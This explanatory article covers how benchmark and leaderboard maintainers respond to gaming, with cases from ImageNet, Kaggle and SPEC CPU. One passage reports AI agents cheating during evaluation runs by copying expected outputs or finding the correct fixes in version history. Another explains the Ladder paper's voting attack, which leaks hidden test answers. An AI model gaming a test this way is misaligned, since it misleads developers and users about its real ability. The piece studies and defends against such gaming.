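# How benchmark maintainers respond when their leaderboards become optimization targets

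## What leaderboards measure and how maintainers can respond to gaming

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems by benchmark score or by people's votes. A maintainer is the person or organization that runs a benchmark or leaderboard and can change its rules. People consult leaderboards to judge how well a system will do on work outside the test, and a score's signal is the information it gives about that performance. The signal weakens once developers train, tune or select their systems to win. Maintainers of several well-known leaderboards have responded by hiding answers, limiting access, correcting scores, rewriting rules, replacing tests or shutting the leaderboard down.

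Gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in the ability or behavior it is meant to measure. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for strategic actions. A broader definition that includes accidents suits maintainers better, because intent is hard to see from outside and the score is misleading either way.

### How a test becomes a competition

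To create a leaderboard, maintainers split a body of data into a training set and a test set, let developers do anything they like with the training set, rank their models on the test set, and publish the ranking. Statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, as Moritz Hardt recounts in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use.

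Freiesleben and Zezulka, cited by Gordienko and colleagues, argue that a benchmark result alone measures at best performance on one dataset and learning problem, and that any stronger claim needs further assumptions. But most users of a ranking want the stronger claim. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists among these users companies choosing a model to deploy, regulators judging whether a system is ready for use, and journalists reporting on the state of the field. A lab that takes first place gains downloads, citations and institutional trust.

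A high score also helps a company sell its models. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarking in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and found that companies use scores to attract customers and investors. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark. Hardt notes that chief executives recite their models' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. Ranking models has itself become a business. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that one leaderboard company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. The European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, so a score can also affect what a company may legally do.

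### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply to guide policy. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and those the banks had chosen broke down the most. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regular pattern in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

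The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same conclusion about social statistics around the same time. He argued that the more people use a statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples resembles gaming an AI benchmark. Private contractors in Texarkana taught struggling pupils and earned money according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. They turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the scores became the goal.

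Goodhart adds that authorities that have set a target want to show they are meeting it, so they may not act on manipulation they notice. A leaderboard maintainer that depends on the goodwill or fees of the companies it ranks has a similar reason to ignore gaming.

For model rankings, Goodhart's law holds less strictly than its slogan suggests. Developers competed fiercely for about a decade on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, yet their models ranked in the same order on other data. *ImageNot* (2024) describes a dataset that researchers built to differ from ImageNet as much as possible, and models trained on it from scratch kept their ImageNet order. According to Hardt, absolute accuracies do not carry over, even between similar datasets. Both findings could be true if competition inflates every model's score by about the same amount, because that would leave the order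 unchanged.

A ranking suffers mainly when some models' scores are inflated more than others', and Hardt sees more opportunity for that today. Developers now train models on huge crawls of the web, and nobody outside the lab knows what those crawls contain. A worse model may therefore rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test.

### Five routes to an inflated score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. For example, a lab might train on web data that includes a forum where students have posted the answer key. Eriksson and colleagues describe how Narayanan and Kapoor checked OpenAI's GPT-4 for contamination in 2023, using problems from a programming contest site. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before September 5, 2021, but none of the easy ones added later. Outsiders can rarely run such a clear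 check, and developers rarely disclose the overlap themselves. Of 30 models in a 2024 study, only 9 came with a report on how much their training data overlapped with the test.

Selective reporting, in which a developer tests several versions of a system and publishes only the best result, can inflate a score without any leaked test data. For example, a lab might enter ten versions under code names, each with a true score of 70, and announce only the highest scorer. If luck shifts each measured score independently with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 points, the announced score will be about 73 on average. A rival of the same quality that enters once will average 70.

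When people or other models grade the answers, a developer can exploit the graders' biases. For example, a company that notices voters favor long replies with headings might train its chatbot to write that way, whether or not the extra text helps anyone. Hardt points out that language models used as judges favor their own output.

Tuning for the test's quirks is harder to define. If the right option on a multiple-choice test is often conspicuously long, a developer can raise its model's score by training it to pick any option that stands out for its length, even though no question has leaked. Milder forms are hard to separate from ordinary practice. Gordienko and colleagues distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", in which a developer uses knowledge of the kind of task in the test to choose training material. A model that practices on arithmetic problems does get better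 at arithmetic, and people can disagree about where preparation ends and gaming begins. Campbell noted the same dispute over tutoring pupils with similar items from other tests.

The last route is cheating by the model during the run. It has grown with the spread of agents, models that act on a computer by running programs or searching the web. For example, an agent told to repair a faulty program may find the file of expected outputs and copy them into its answer, even if nobody at the lab intended this. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, states that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating. Some test environments still contained the project's version history, including the correct fix, and in other cases an agent could find reference solutions on the web. Poolside removed the version history, offered this change to the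 maintainers, and then searched its own models' runs for these strategies. It found no significant cheating.

### What a maintainer can do

A maintainer can keep a test set private by withholding its questions or answers from the public and from developers. This makes contamination much harder, but it doesn't address a judge's preferences, and it prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions for errors or bias. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that private test sets give whoever holds the questions sole control over access, updates and scoring.

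Even when the answers are hidden, scores reveal information about them. A developer who changes a model slightly, submits it, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats this hundreds of times will gradually fit the model to the hidden answers without seeing them. A second measure is therefore to limit access, by allowing fewer submissions or giving less feedback on each. Limiting submissions also curbs selective reporting, provided the maintainer can tell who is behind each entry.

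Maintainers can correct the metric without changing the tasks. On a leaderboard of votes, they can estimate how much response length and formatting influence voters and remove that effect. On a leaderboard that combines many tasks, they can change how the scores are combined. Under an ordinary average, a gain of 60 points on one task counts as much as a gain of 5 points on each of twelve. "Mean win rate" averages the share of rivals a model beats on each task, so beating a rival by a wide margin counts no more than beating it narrowly. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a given model on to lift it to first place. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks under the ordinary average and 22 under mean win rate. However, under mean win rate, each model's score depends on which other models are in the ranking. Hardt warns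 that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders.

Maintainers can police the rules by stating what developers and their models may do, checking compliance, and disqualifying or rescoring offenders. This is the obvious response to cheating by a model, because a record of the run shows what the model did. It works less well against contamination, because the evidence is in a company's private training data. Wohnig and colleagues propose borrowing from school examinations by running every model in the same sealed environment and logging all inputs and outputs.

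They would also replace a fixed share of the questions each round and publish the old ones for study. Replacing tasks, whether gradually or all at once, avoids contamination for a time, but it costs money and makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's. The remaining option is to retire the benchmark, which means the maintainer stops running or endorsing it. Even then, it may remain influential, since neglected benchmarks, as Wohnig and colleagues observe, continue to shape perceptions and citations.

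### Three checks on whether the signal came back

After changing the rules, a maintainer usually announces that the leaderboard is trustworthy again. There are three ways to test this claim.

Maintainers can check whether the ranking replicates on fresh questions. The order of the models matters more than their scores, as ImageNet illustrates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranks 25 entries on public tasks and again on held-out ones. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, was 0.87. Ignoring ties, this means that about 280 of the 300 pairs of entries kept their order and about 20 flipped. That is a good result for a new benchmark, but it would mean more after two years of competition, because developers have had little time to optimize for it.

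The ranking should also agree with a measure that other people have produced by a different method, such as expert judgments or success at real work. Disagreement is harder to interpret than agreement because it may come from gaming or from the two measures testing different abilities. Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that benchmarks can rank models differently even when they appear to measure the same capability.

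Finally, the benchmark should withstand a new attempt to game it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) tested agent benchmarks this way. It built exploits that raise scores without any contamination in order to measure how serious the design flaws were. A successful exploit proves that a benchmark can be gamed, but a failed attempt shows only that the team did not find an exploit with the effort it spent.

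### Headroom and signal

Maintainers make many repairs because scores have bunched near the top. A benchmark is saturated when it runs out of headroom, the distance between the best current score and the highest attainable one, or when the leading systems score too close together to tell apart. The natural remedy is a harder test, which lowers all scores and widens the gaps between them, so the leaderboard appears to work again.

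Suppose two hypothetical models take a multiple-choice test of 100 questions, and in 20 of them the right option is conspicuously long. Model B's developer has trained it to pick such options, while Model A doesn't use this cue. Model A solves 96 questions. Model B solves 95% of the 80 sound questions, which gives it 76 points, and gets the other 20 right by picking the long option, so it also scores 96. The maintainer then writes a much harder test, but the right option is again conspicuously long in 20 of the 100 questions. Model A solves half the test and scores 50. Model B solves only 40% of the sound questions, which gives it 32 points, but it gets the other 20 right as before and scores 52.

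| Test | Model A | Model B | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 96% | 96% | 4 points |
| Harder test | 50% | 52% | 48 points |
| Harder test, 80 sound questions only | 50% | 40% | 50 points |

The harder test has twelve times as much headroom, but the worse model, Model B, is in first place. On the old test, the trick gained Model B only one point because it would have solved 19 of the 20 flawed questions anyway. On the harder test, it would have solved only 8 of them, so the trick gains it 12 points. Dropping the flawed questions puts the models in the right order and barely changes the headroom.

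Comparing the results with real work would expose the problem. So would testing a program that never reads the questions, picks any option that stands out for length, and otherwise guesses among the four. It would score about 40, compared with 25 for pure guessing. New questions from the same writers would not expose the problem, because they would have the same flaw and Model B would win again.

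How a maintainer makes a test harder can distort the ranking. Wohnig and colleagues criticize Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, because its organizers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This filter guarantees plenty of room for scores to rise, but it puts those five models at a disadvantage against any new model of equal ability.

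## ImageNet and Kaggle: hidden answers and limits on submissions

From 2010 the organizers of ImageNet ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They gave contestants the training photographs with labels and the test photographs without them. Contestants uploaded their guesses to a server, which returned a score. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers explain that they chose this arrangement because publishing the answers would have made it too easy to fit a program to the test, and running every contestant's software in-house was infeasible with a test set of up to 100,000 images.

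After each ImageNet contest, the server stayed open so researchers could keep testing new programs. The organizers limited each team to two submissions a week to discourage tuning on the test data. In 2014 they reported that they had never had a problem with abuse.

### The Baidu case

Between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu made at least 200 submissions through at least 30 accounts, according to the organizers' statement on the ImageNet (2015) website. The team made more than 40 of these submissions within five days in March. A limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

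Baidu's team used the server to claim a record. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error rate of 4.58%, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. Google had reported 4.82% and Microsoft 4.94% earlier that year, so Baidu's claimed lead over Google was 0.24 percentage points.

The organizers noticed the irregularities on May 14. Five days later they posted a first notice that one group had evaded the limit by using multiple accounts, and on June 2 they named Baidu. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results, and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. AIwire (2015) and other outlets called this a ban. Ren Wu apologized on the team's behalf for "this mistake". To stay neutral, the organizers declined to help any team interpret or review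 its results. They published no estimate of how much the extra submissions had helped.

### How much luck 200 submissions can buy

The organizers named two advantages of submitting so often. A team can pick the best of many nearly identical programs, and it can use test results to decide what to work on next. The first is fairly easy to estimate.

Suppose a team enters k equally good programs, each of which gets any given photograph wrong with probability p. On a test of n photographs, each measured error rate will typically miss the true one by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. If the misses are independent, the best entry will look better than it really is by, on average,

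√(p(1 − p)/n) × m(k),

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. With p = 0.0458 and n = 100,000, the standard error is 0.066 percentage points.

| Entries (k) | m(k) | Average gain from picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 (the most the rule allowed) | 2.2 | 0.15 points |
| 200 (the confirmed minimum) | 2.7 | 0.18 points |
| 400 | 3.0 | 0.20 points |

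This kind of luck could therefore account for up to three quarters of Baidu's lead over Google. But a team that obeyed the rule for the same 24 weeks could have gained almost as much from it. Because m(k) grows slowly, a cap on submissions does little to reduce the gain from picking the best entry unless the cap is very low. A bigger test set does more, since quadrupling the number of photographs halves the gain.

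The 0.18 points are an upper bound on the average gain from picking, because Baidu's entries can't have been independent. Programs from one team, trained on the same photographs, mostly fail on the same images. A test set that happens to favor one entry therefore tends to raise the scores of the others too, which leaves less spread to choose from. If errors were independent, one of two entries at this error rate would be right and the other wrong on about 9% of the photographs. If they differed on only 2%, the average gain from 200 entries would drop to about 0.09 points. Even programs of quite different design share many errors. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected from independent errors.

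The bound covers only the first advantage, though. A team that builds its next entry out of earlier scores can gain much more.

### How repeated scores leak the answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that requires no skill at the task whatsoever. Take a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and an attacker who may submit 1,000 times:

1. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, give or take 0.8 points.
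2. The attacker keeps the roughly 500 lists that scored above 50%. These agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, on average 50.6% of the time.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the answer that most of the kept lists contain, and submits the result.

The combined list should score about 61%. Each kept list matches the hidden answers only slightly more often than chance, but these small advantages add up in the vote while the random errors largely cancel. Picking the best of the 1,000 lists would yield only about 52.6%. On new questions both would score 50%, because both consist entirely of guesses.

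The voting attack is an extreme case of adaptive overfitting, in which a developer uses feedback from a test to fit a system to its particular questions. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score does a milder version of this, probably without thinking of it as an attack. The gain from picking the best of k entries grows roughly as √(log k / n), whereas the gain from the voting attack grows as √(k/n). A cap on submissions therefore helps against the voting attack, which would reach only about 52.5% with 48 submissions.

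### Kaggle's second test set

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, accepts that contestants will overfit to the scores they see and uses other data to choose the winner. It divides the test questions into a public and a private part, usually at random, and contestants submit answers to all of them without knowing which part a question belongs to. During the competition, Kaggle shows only the score on the public part. After the deadline, it reveals the private scores, which determine the final ranking. It also limits how often people can submit.

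In a competition on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and that its performance curve had a sharp peak on the public data that was absent on the private data.

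Other organizers have adopted the design. According to *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (2026), the AI City Challenge, a computer vision contest, scored entries in 2024 on a random half of its hidden test set and recomputed the ranking on the whole set after the deadline. It did the same in 2025. The drawbacks are that the public leaderboard is based on less data and may still show inflated scores before the deadline.

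### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a method called the Ladder to make the public leaderboard itself reliable. The server stores a team's best score so far and shows a new score only if it beats the old one by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. The voting attack depends on telling slightly lucky entries from slightly unlucky ones, which contestants can no longer do. Each revealed improvement also raises the score that the next entry must beat, so random entries succeed less and less often.

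They proved that the Ladder's worst-case error grows only as the cube root of log(k)/n, however cleverly the contestant chooses the entries. The version they recommend for real competitions sets the margin automatically. The server compares the new entry with the previous best question by question and requires an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference.

In simulated attacks on a test with 4,000 public labels, ordinary Kaggle scores moved far from the true scores as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected by chance. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. Because that contest had little overfitting, the replay is evidence only that the Ladder does no harm. The case that it helps rests on the proof and the simulations.

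The method has two known weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that contestants can still severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so a team with 30 accounts would require about 30 times as much data.

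Entrants can evade submission caps by using multiple accounts, which is hard to police. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025), written by the organizers of a later series of vision contests, reports some evidence that entrants did this. The organizers could not prove it and took no action.

### Did the overfitting happen?

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning programs on ImageNet for almost ten years, which in theory could have badly distorted the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this by rebuilding the test. They collected 10,000 new photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals, and had crowd workers check the labels under instructions modeled on the original ones. They also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark,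 using 2,000 new images that came from the larger collection behind the original and were labeled by two of the researchers. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on both new tests.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test set and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 set, but the models' ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the model that had ranked first came third and the one that had ranked fourth came first, but most models moved by no more than a place or so.

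The drop alone could mean overfitting or harder photographs, so Recht and colleagues compared the drop across models. If overfitting were the cause, later models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, but they lost the least. Each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and the figure for CIFAR-10 was 1.7. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

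Statistical bias in how the new photographs were selected now explains most of the drop. Recht and colleagues had measured the share of crowd workers who thought each photograph's label fitted, and had matched the new set to the old on this share. When they instead chose the photographs that workers picked most often, accuracy rose 2 points above the original level. But the matching relied on as few as ten workers per photograph, so some of the many unclear images in Flickr's raw search results got a high share by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, asked 40 workers about each image. Workers accepted the label 85.2% of the time for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 points of an original 11.7-point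 drop.

Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the test set, because most papers reported results on it. The organizers had published the validation answers, so anyone could score a model on the original set as often as they liked. The ranking still held on the rebuilt set, so the test server can't be credited with keeping it sound.

Kaggle offered a cleaner experiment because its public and private questions usually come from one random split, so they should be equally hard. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with 35,000. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In 29 of these, the average gap was between about −2 and +2 points, spread evenly around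 zero, as chance would produce. The other five had very small test sets or, in one case, a split that wasn't random. Among the top 10% of entries, where overfitting should be worst, they found some signs of it, but the effect was typically below one point. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. Their data can't resolve this, because Kaggle restricted submissions in these competitions and contestants knew that a private score would decide the winner, so they had little reason to optimize for the public one. The ImageNet validation set had neither protection, so it is better evidence for the doubt Roelofs and colleagues raise.

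One reason people did much less damage than the voting attack would is that their models were similar, which left less random variation between scores to exploit. Mania and colleagues calculate that even without this similarity, a set of 50,000 images could measure about 257,000 models to within one point, provided nobody chose the models in response to earlier scores. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason: researchers who look only for a clear improvement on the previous best, and ignore small fluctuations, are in effect following the Ladder's rule themselves.

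### When models train on the web

These reassuring results come from a period when developers mostly trained on data the organizers supplied and learned about a hidden test only through its scores. Each submission leaked a little information about the test, so maintainers could limit the leak by capping submissions. A cap can't prevent contamination from web data, which happens before submission. Contamination can also inflate some models' scores more than others', so the steady relationship that Recht and colleagues found between old and new scores may not hold for models trained on web data.

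Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) make this argument from their experience at Kaggle in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They were surprised that overfitting turned out to be a minor problem, and they now consider leakage the main one. Every major language model they tested showed detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test datasets. They propose treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it over a network to a model. This standard also casts doubt on private questions that maintainers send to a company's model through its interface.

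Their remedy is to evaluate models the way Kaggle runs competitions. Many teams face a new task at the same time, and the platform runs their submitted models on its own machines without internet access. Better still, the answers don't exist yet when the teams submit. In a contest on predicting what proteins do, 1,625 teams made predictions about proteins whose functions no laboratory had determined, and the organizers scored them months later against newly published findings. The organizers of the Konwinski Prize, for programs that fix software bugs, froze the entries for three months and then tested them on bugs reported in the meantime.

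Kaggle has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument against leakage is sound, because no model can have memorized an answer that nobody knew. The practical limits are more troublesome. A company that won't hand over its model can't take part in an offline test, which excludes many of the systems people most want to compare. A result that arrives three months late may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. Sculley and colleagues also concede that outsiders can't reproduce a test that stays secret, but they would accept this to get more trustworthy scores.

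Competitions can also leak their hidden answers by accident. In one Kaggle contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrials, the organizers processed the files in order of their correct answers and forgot to reset the timestamps, so contestants could work out the answers from when each file was saved.

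## SPEC CPU: rules against tuning for the test

Makers of processor benchmarks have no equivalent of ImageNet's hidden answers, because a company that wants a score has to run the test programs on its own machine. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of competing computer companies, therefore gives testers the full source code of its programs. It tries to prevent gaming with rules about how testers may prepare, and it lets their competitors check the results.

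Four workstation makers (Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun) and the trade paper *E. E. Times* founded SPEC in October 1988. Vendors were then advertising speed in millions of instructions per second, although one instruction on one machine could do as much work as several on another. The usual test programs were small, and Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* describes them as "prone to compiler tricks". Dixit worked at IBM, one of the 22 vendors that belonged to SPEC by the early 1990s.

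SPEC's members wanted real applications as benchmarks. Engineers from 10 to 15 companies would meet for five or six days to get candidate programs running on every company's hardware. A program then needed two thirds of the steering committee's votes before it went to the whole membership for another vote, so no single vendor could force the inclusion of a program it favored.

SPEC scores a machine on each program by dividing the time a fixed reference computer takes by the time the tested machine takes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. In a suite of ten programs, doubling the speed of any one raises the overall score by about 7%.

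### How a compiler can favor one program

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular processor. Two compilers can turn the same source code into programs that run at very different speeds. SPEC lets testers choose the compiler and its settings, known as flags. Customers use compilers too, so a better compiler is a real improvement for them.

A compiler writer who has the test program can add an optimization for a pattern that occurs in that program and almost nowhere else. In the crudest version, the compiler recognizes the program by its name and substitutes a faster, prewritten routine. This raises the score without helping customers who run other programs.

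### matrix300

SPEC's first suite, released in October 1989, had ten programs. One of them, matrix300, only multiplied matrices and spent 99% of its running time in a single line of code.

A straightforward matrix multiplication reuses numbers. Between uses, newer data often pushes them out of the cache, the small fast memory next to the processor, so the processor has to fetch them again from slower main memory. A technique called blocking divides the matrices into tiles that fit in the cache and finishes the work on one set of tiles before loading the next. SPEC had included matrix300 to exercise the memory system, but blocking removed most of the benchmark's memory traffic.

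*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* compares two compilers on an IBM Powerstation 550. The enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster and also sped up nasa7, which likewise consisted of small numerical routines, but it left the other eight programs in the suite essentially unchanged. With this compiler, the IBM machine ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the reference computer and the other programs roughly 30 to 140 times as fast. A ninefold gain on one program raises a ten-program score by about 25% and the average of the six floating-point programs, which calculate with decimal fractions, by about 44%.

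This was less clearly cheating than it appears from the numbers. Case, in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (September 1992), describes blocking as a legitimate and important improvement, and objects only that matrix300 had too much weight in the overall score. Dixit rejects the view that gains from software are cheating, since many of them help other applications. Mashey, in *gcc as benchmark?* (1995), distinguishes compiler writers' "frenzied efforts" to crack a benchmark from natural improvements that happen to ruin one, and puts matrix300 in the second group. However, the IBM test used special flags for matrix300 and nasa7 that it did not use for the other eight programs, so a general technique was aimed at the test in this case. Either way, a buyer who expected a 25% faster machine would usually have been disappointed.

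When SPEC replaced the suite in January 1992, it dropped matrix300 and increased the number of floating-point programs from six to 14. It also moved the programs' input data into separate files. The inputs to matrix300 had been constants in the source code, so an aggressive compiler could have computed most of the answer before the timed run began.

Floating-point scores fell, and they fell much further for some vendors than for others. Dixit's tables list results for the same models on both suites:

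| Machine | 1989 suite | 1992 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 6000/340 | 88.7 | 51.9 | −41% |
| SGI Crimson | 77.8 | 61.5 | −21% |
| IBM 6000/320H | 68.8 | 39.4 | −43% |
| HP 9000/710 | 62.4 | 47.6 | −24% |
| Sun SPARCstation 2 | 27.4 | 22.7 | −17% |

The IBM 340 beat the Crimson by 14% on the old suite, but the Crimson beat it by 18% on the new one. The 320H and the HP 710 also changed places. By contrast, when ImageNet models were tested on new photographs, their scores dropped but their order stayed the same.

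Matrix300 probably explains much of the reversal, though some of it may come from the nine newly added programs. The Powerstation 550's published floating-point score on the old suite was 123. If that score includes the 730 on matrix300, leaving the program out would cut it to about 86, a drop of 30%.

The correction took time to reach buyers. SPEC kept selling the old suite, and eight months after the new one came out, Case found that vendors still liked to quote scores from the old suite because they were usually higher.

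### The 2024 ruling

The second case involves xalancbmk, a program that converts documents from XML, a structured text format, into web pages and other formats. It is one of ten programs in the integer part of SPEC's CPU 2017 suite.

In early 2024 SPEC ruled that versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of an Intel compiler had used prior knowledge of xalancbmk's code and data "to perform a transformation that has narrow applicability". ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the ruling in February. The count of flagged results rose as people searched the database, reaching over 2,500 in a ServeTheHome follow-up, *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, and more than 2,600 in Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*.

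SPEC attached a note to each of these results and left the score in place. It does not seem to have labeled any of them "non-compliant", its formal term for results that break its rules, so "invalidates" is too strong a word for what it did. For example, in April 2023 SPEC published a score of 282 for an xFusion server (SPEC, 2023). When it reissued the page on January 29, 2024, the score was unchanged and the ruling appeared under "Compiler Notes". SPEC explained that it was keeping the result for historical reference and would publish no more results that used the optimization.

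Tom's Hardware, citing Phoronix, reports a 9% gain in the overall integer score. If all of it came from one program out of ten, that program must have run about 2.4 times as fast, since 1.09 to the tenth power is 2.37. With a 9% gain, the xFusion server would have scored about 259 without the optimization.

ServeTheHome compared results for a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server, tested with the affected compiler, and a Dell server with newer, faster Intel chips and a later compiler that lacked the optimization. The Dell server scored higher on nine of the ten programs but clearly lower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways, but a general hardware difference is unlikely to have slowed only that program.

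Anyone looking at the IBM results in 1991 could see that something was odd about matrix300. The Intel case was much harder to spot because xalancbmk's ratio on the xFusion server was 449, only the fourth highest of the ten benchmarks. A reviewer would have had to compare that ratio with results from an older compiler or examine the machine code.

### What the rules allow

SPEC (2026) released CPU 2026, the current version, on May 5. It has 52 test programs in four suites and is the first major update since 2017. Under its run rules, an optimization must produce correct code for a broader class of programs than the benchmarks, and the vendor must recommend it for such a class. The optimization must also be documented, supported and generally available.

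The availability rule stops vendors from building a special compiler for the test and keeping it in-house. Testers may use unreleased products, but customers must be able to get the final versions within three months of the results' publication. A comparable rule for chatbots would have excluded the specially tuned model that Meta entered on the voting leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

The rules ban "benchmark specials", optimizations so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that they don't reasonably apply to independently written software. To decide whether something is one, SPEC starts with two objective tests:

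- **Test A** counts against the optimization. It is met if the compiler recognizes a benchmark by its name or similar information, if it contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the optimization depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark.
- **Test B** counts in its favor. Someone has to show that it speeds up at least one independent piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the optimization on and off.

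If a method meets only one of the two tests, SPEC decides by that test. If it meets both or neither, SPEC considers less conclusive evidence, such as whether an open community compiler has adopted the method.

The ruling on Intel was based on "narrow applicability", for which Test B sets a low numerical threshold. An optimization that doubles the speed of one SPEC program and makes one piece of outside code 2% faster would pass, unless somebody could also prove Test A. In a suite of 14 programs, the optimization would raise the overall score by about 5%.

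Blocking would easily pass Test B because it speeds up matrix code of all kinds. A ban on specials would therefore not have fixed the 1989 suite, which gave too much weight to a program that a single technique could make much faster, so SPEC had to change the programs. The Intel optimization, by contrast, fits the third condition of Test A almost exactly, and SPEC responded by no longer accepting the compiler's results.

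AI developers could not easily copy Test B. A compiler writer can switch off one optimization and rerun the program. To find out what a batch of training data contributed to a language model, a lab would have to retrain the model without it, which outsiders can't do.

### Base and peak scores

SPEC publishes two kinds of score. For a peak score, testers may choose different optimizations for each program. They may also run a program on training inputs first and give the compiler data about the program's behavior. For a base score, they can't use training runs, and they must compile all programs in the same language within a suite with the same flags, except where a program needs different flags to run. Peak scores are optional, but SPEC won't publish one on its site without the base score.

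A base score is closer to the performance customers get if they want speed but won't tune every program separately. The base rules would also have prohibited giving matrix300 flags on the IBM machine that most of the other programs didn't get.

Requiring uniform flags did not stop the Intel optimization. The xFusion result was a base score, and the tester had used the same optimization flags for xalancbmk and the other three C++ programs. Uniform flags do not prevent tuning for one program when the compiler contains a transformation that suits only that program.

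Even for base scores, the rules explicitly allow testers to try many combinations of flags on the benchmarks and submit the best. This "flag mining" resembles what Kaggle contestants do when they adjust a program to the public leaderboard, but SPEC requires the winning settings to be public, so anyone with the same machine can try them on other software.

### Review by competitors

SPEC employs no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, but it requires them to disclose enough for someone else to repeat the test. The xFusion page lists the memory modules, the firmware version, every compiler flag and the commands that started the run. Testers run each program two or three times, and SPEC counts the slower of two runs or the median of three.

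A committee reviews each result before it appears on SPEC's website. Testers may also publish elsewhere without review, but the rules still apply, and any SPEC member can then request the raw files, which the tester must provide within 10 working days. In SPEC's example, Company B learns from the files that Company A used 50 chips to reach its impressive score, and can then advertise that its own machine scores almost as much with 25. If a result breaks the rules, SPEC can order a new test or require the vendor to make the optimization more general.

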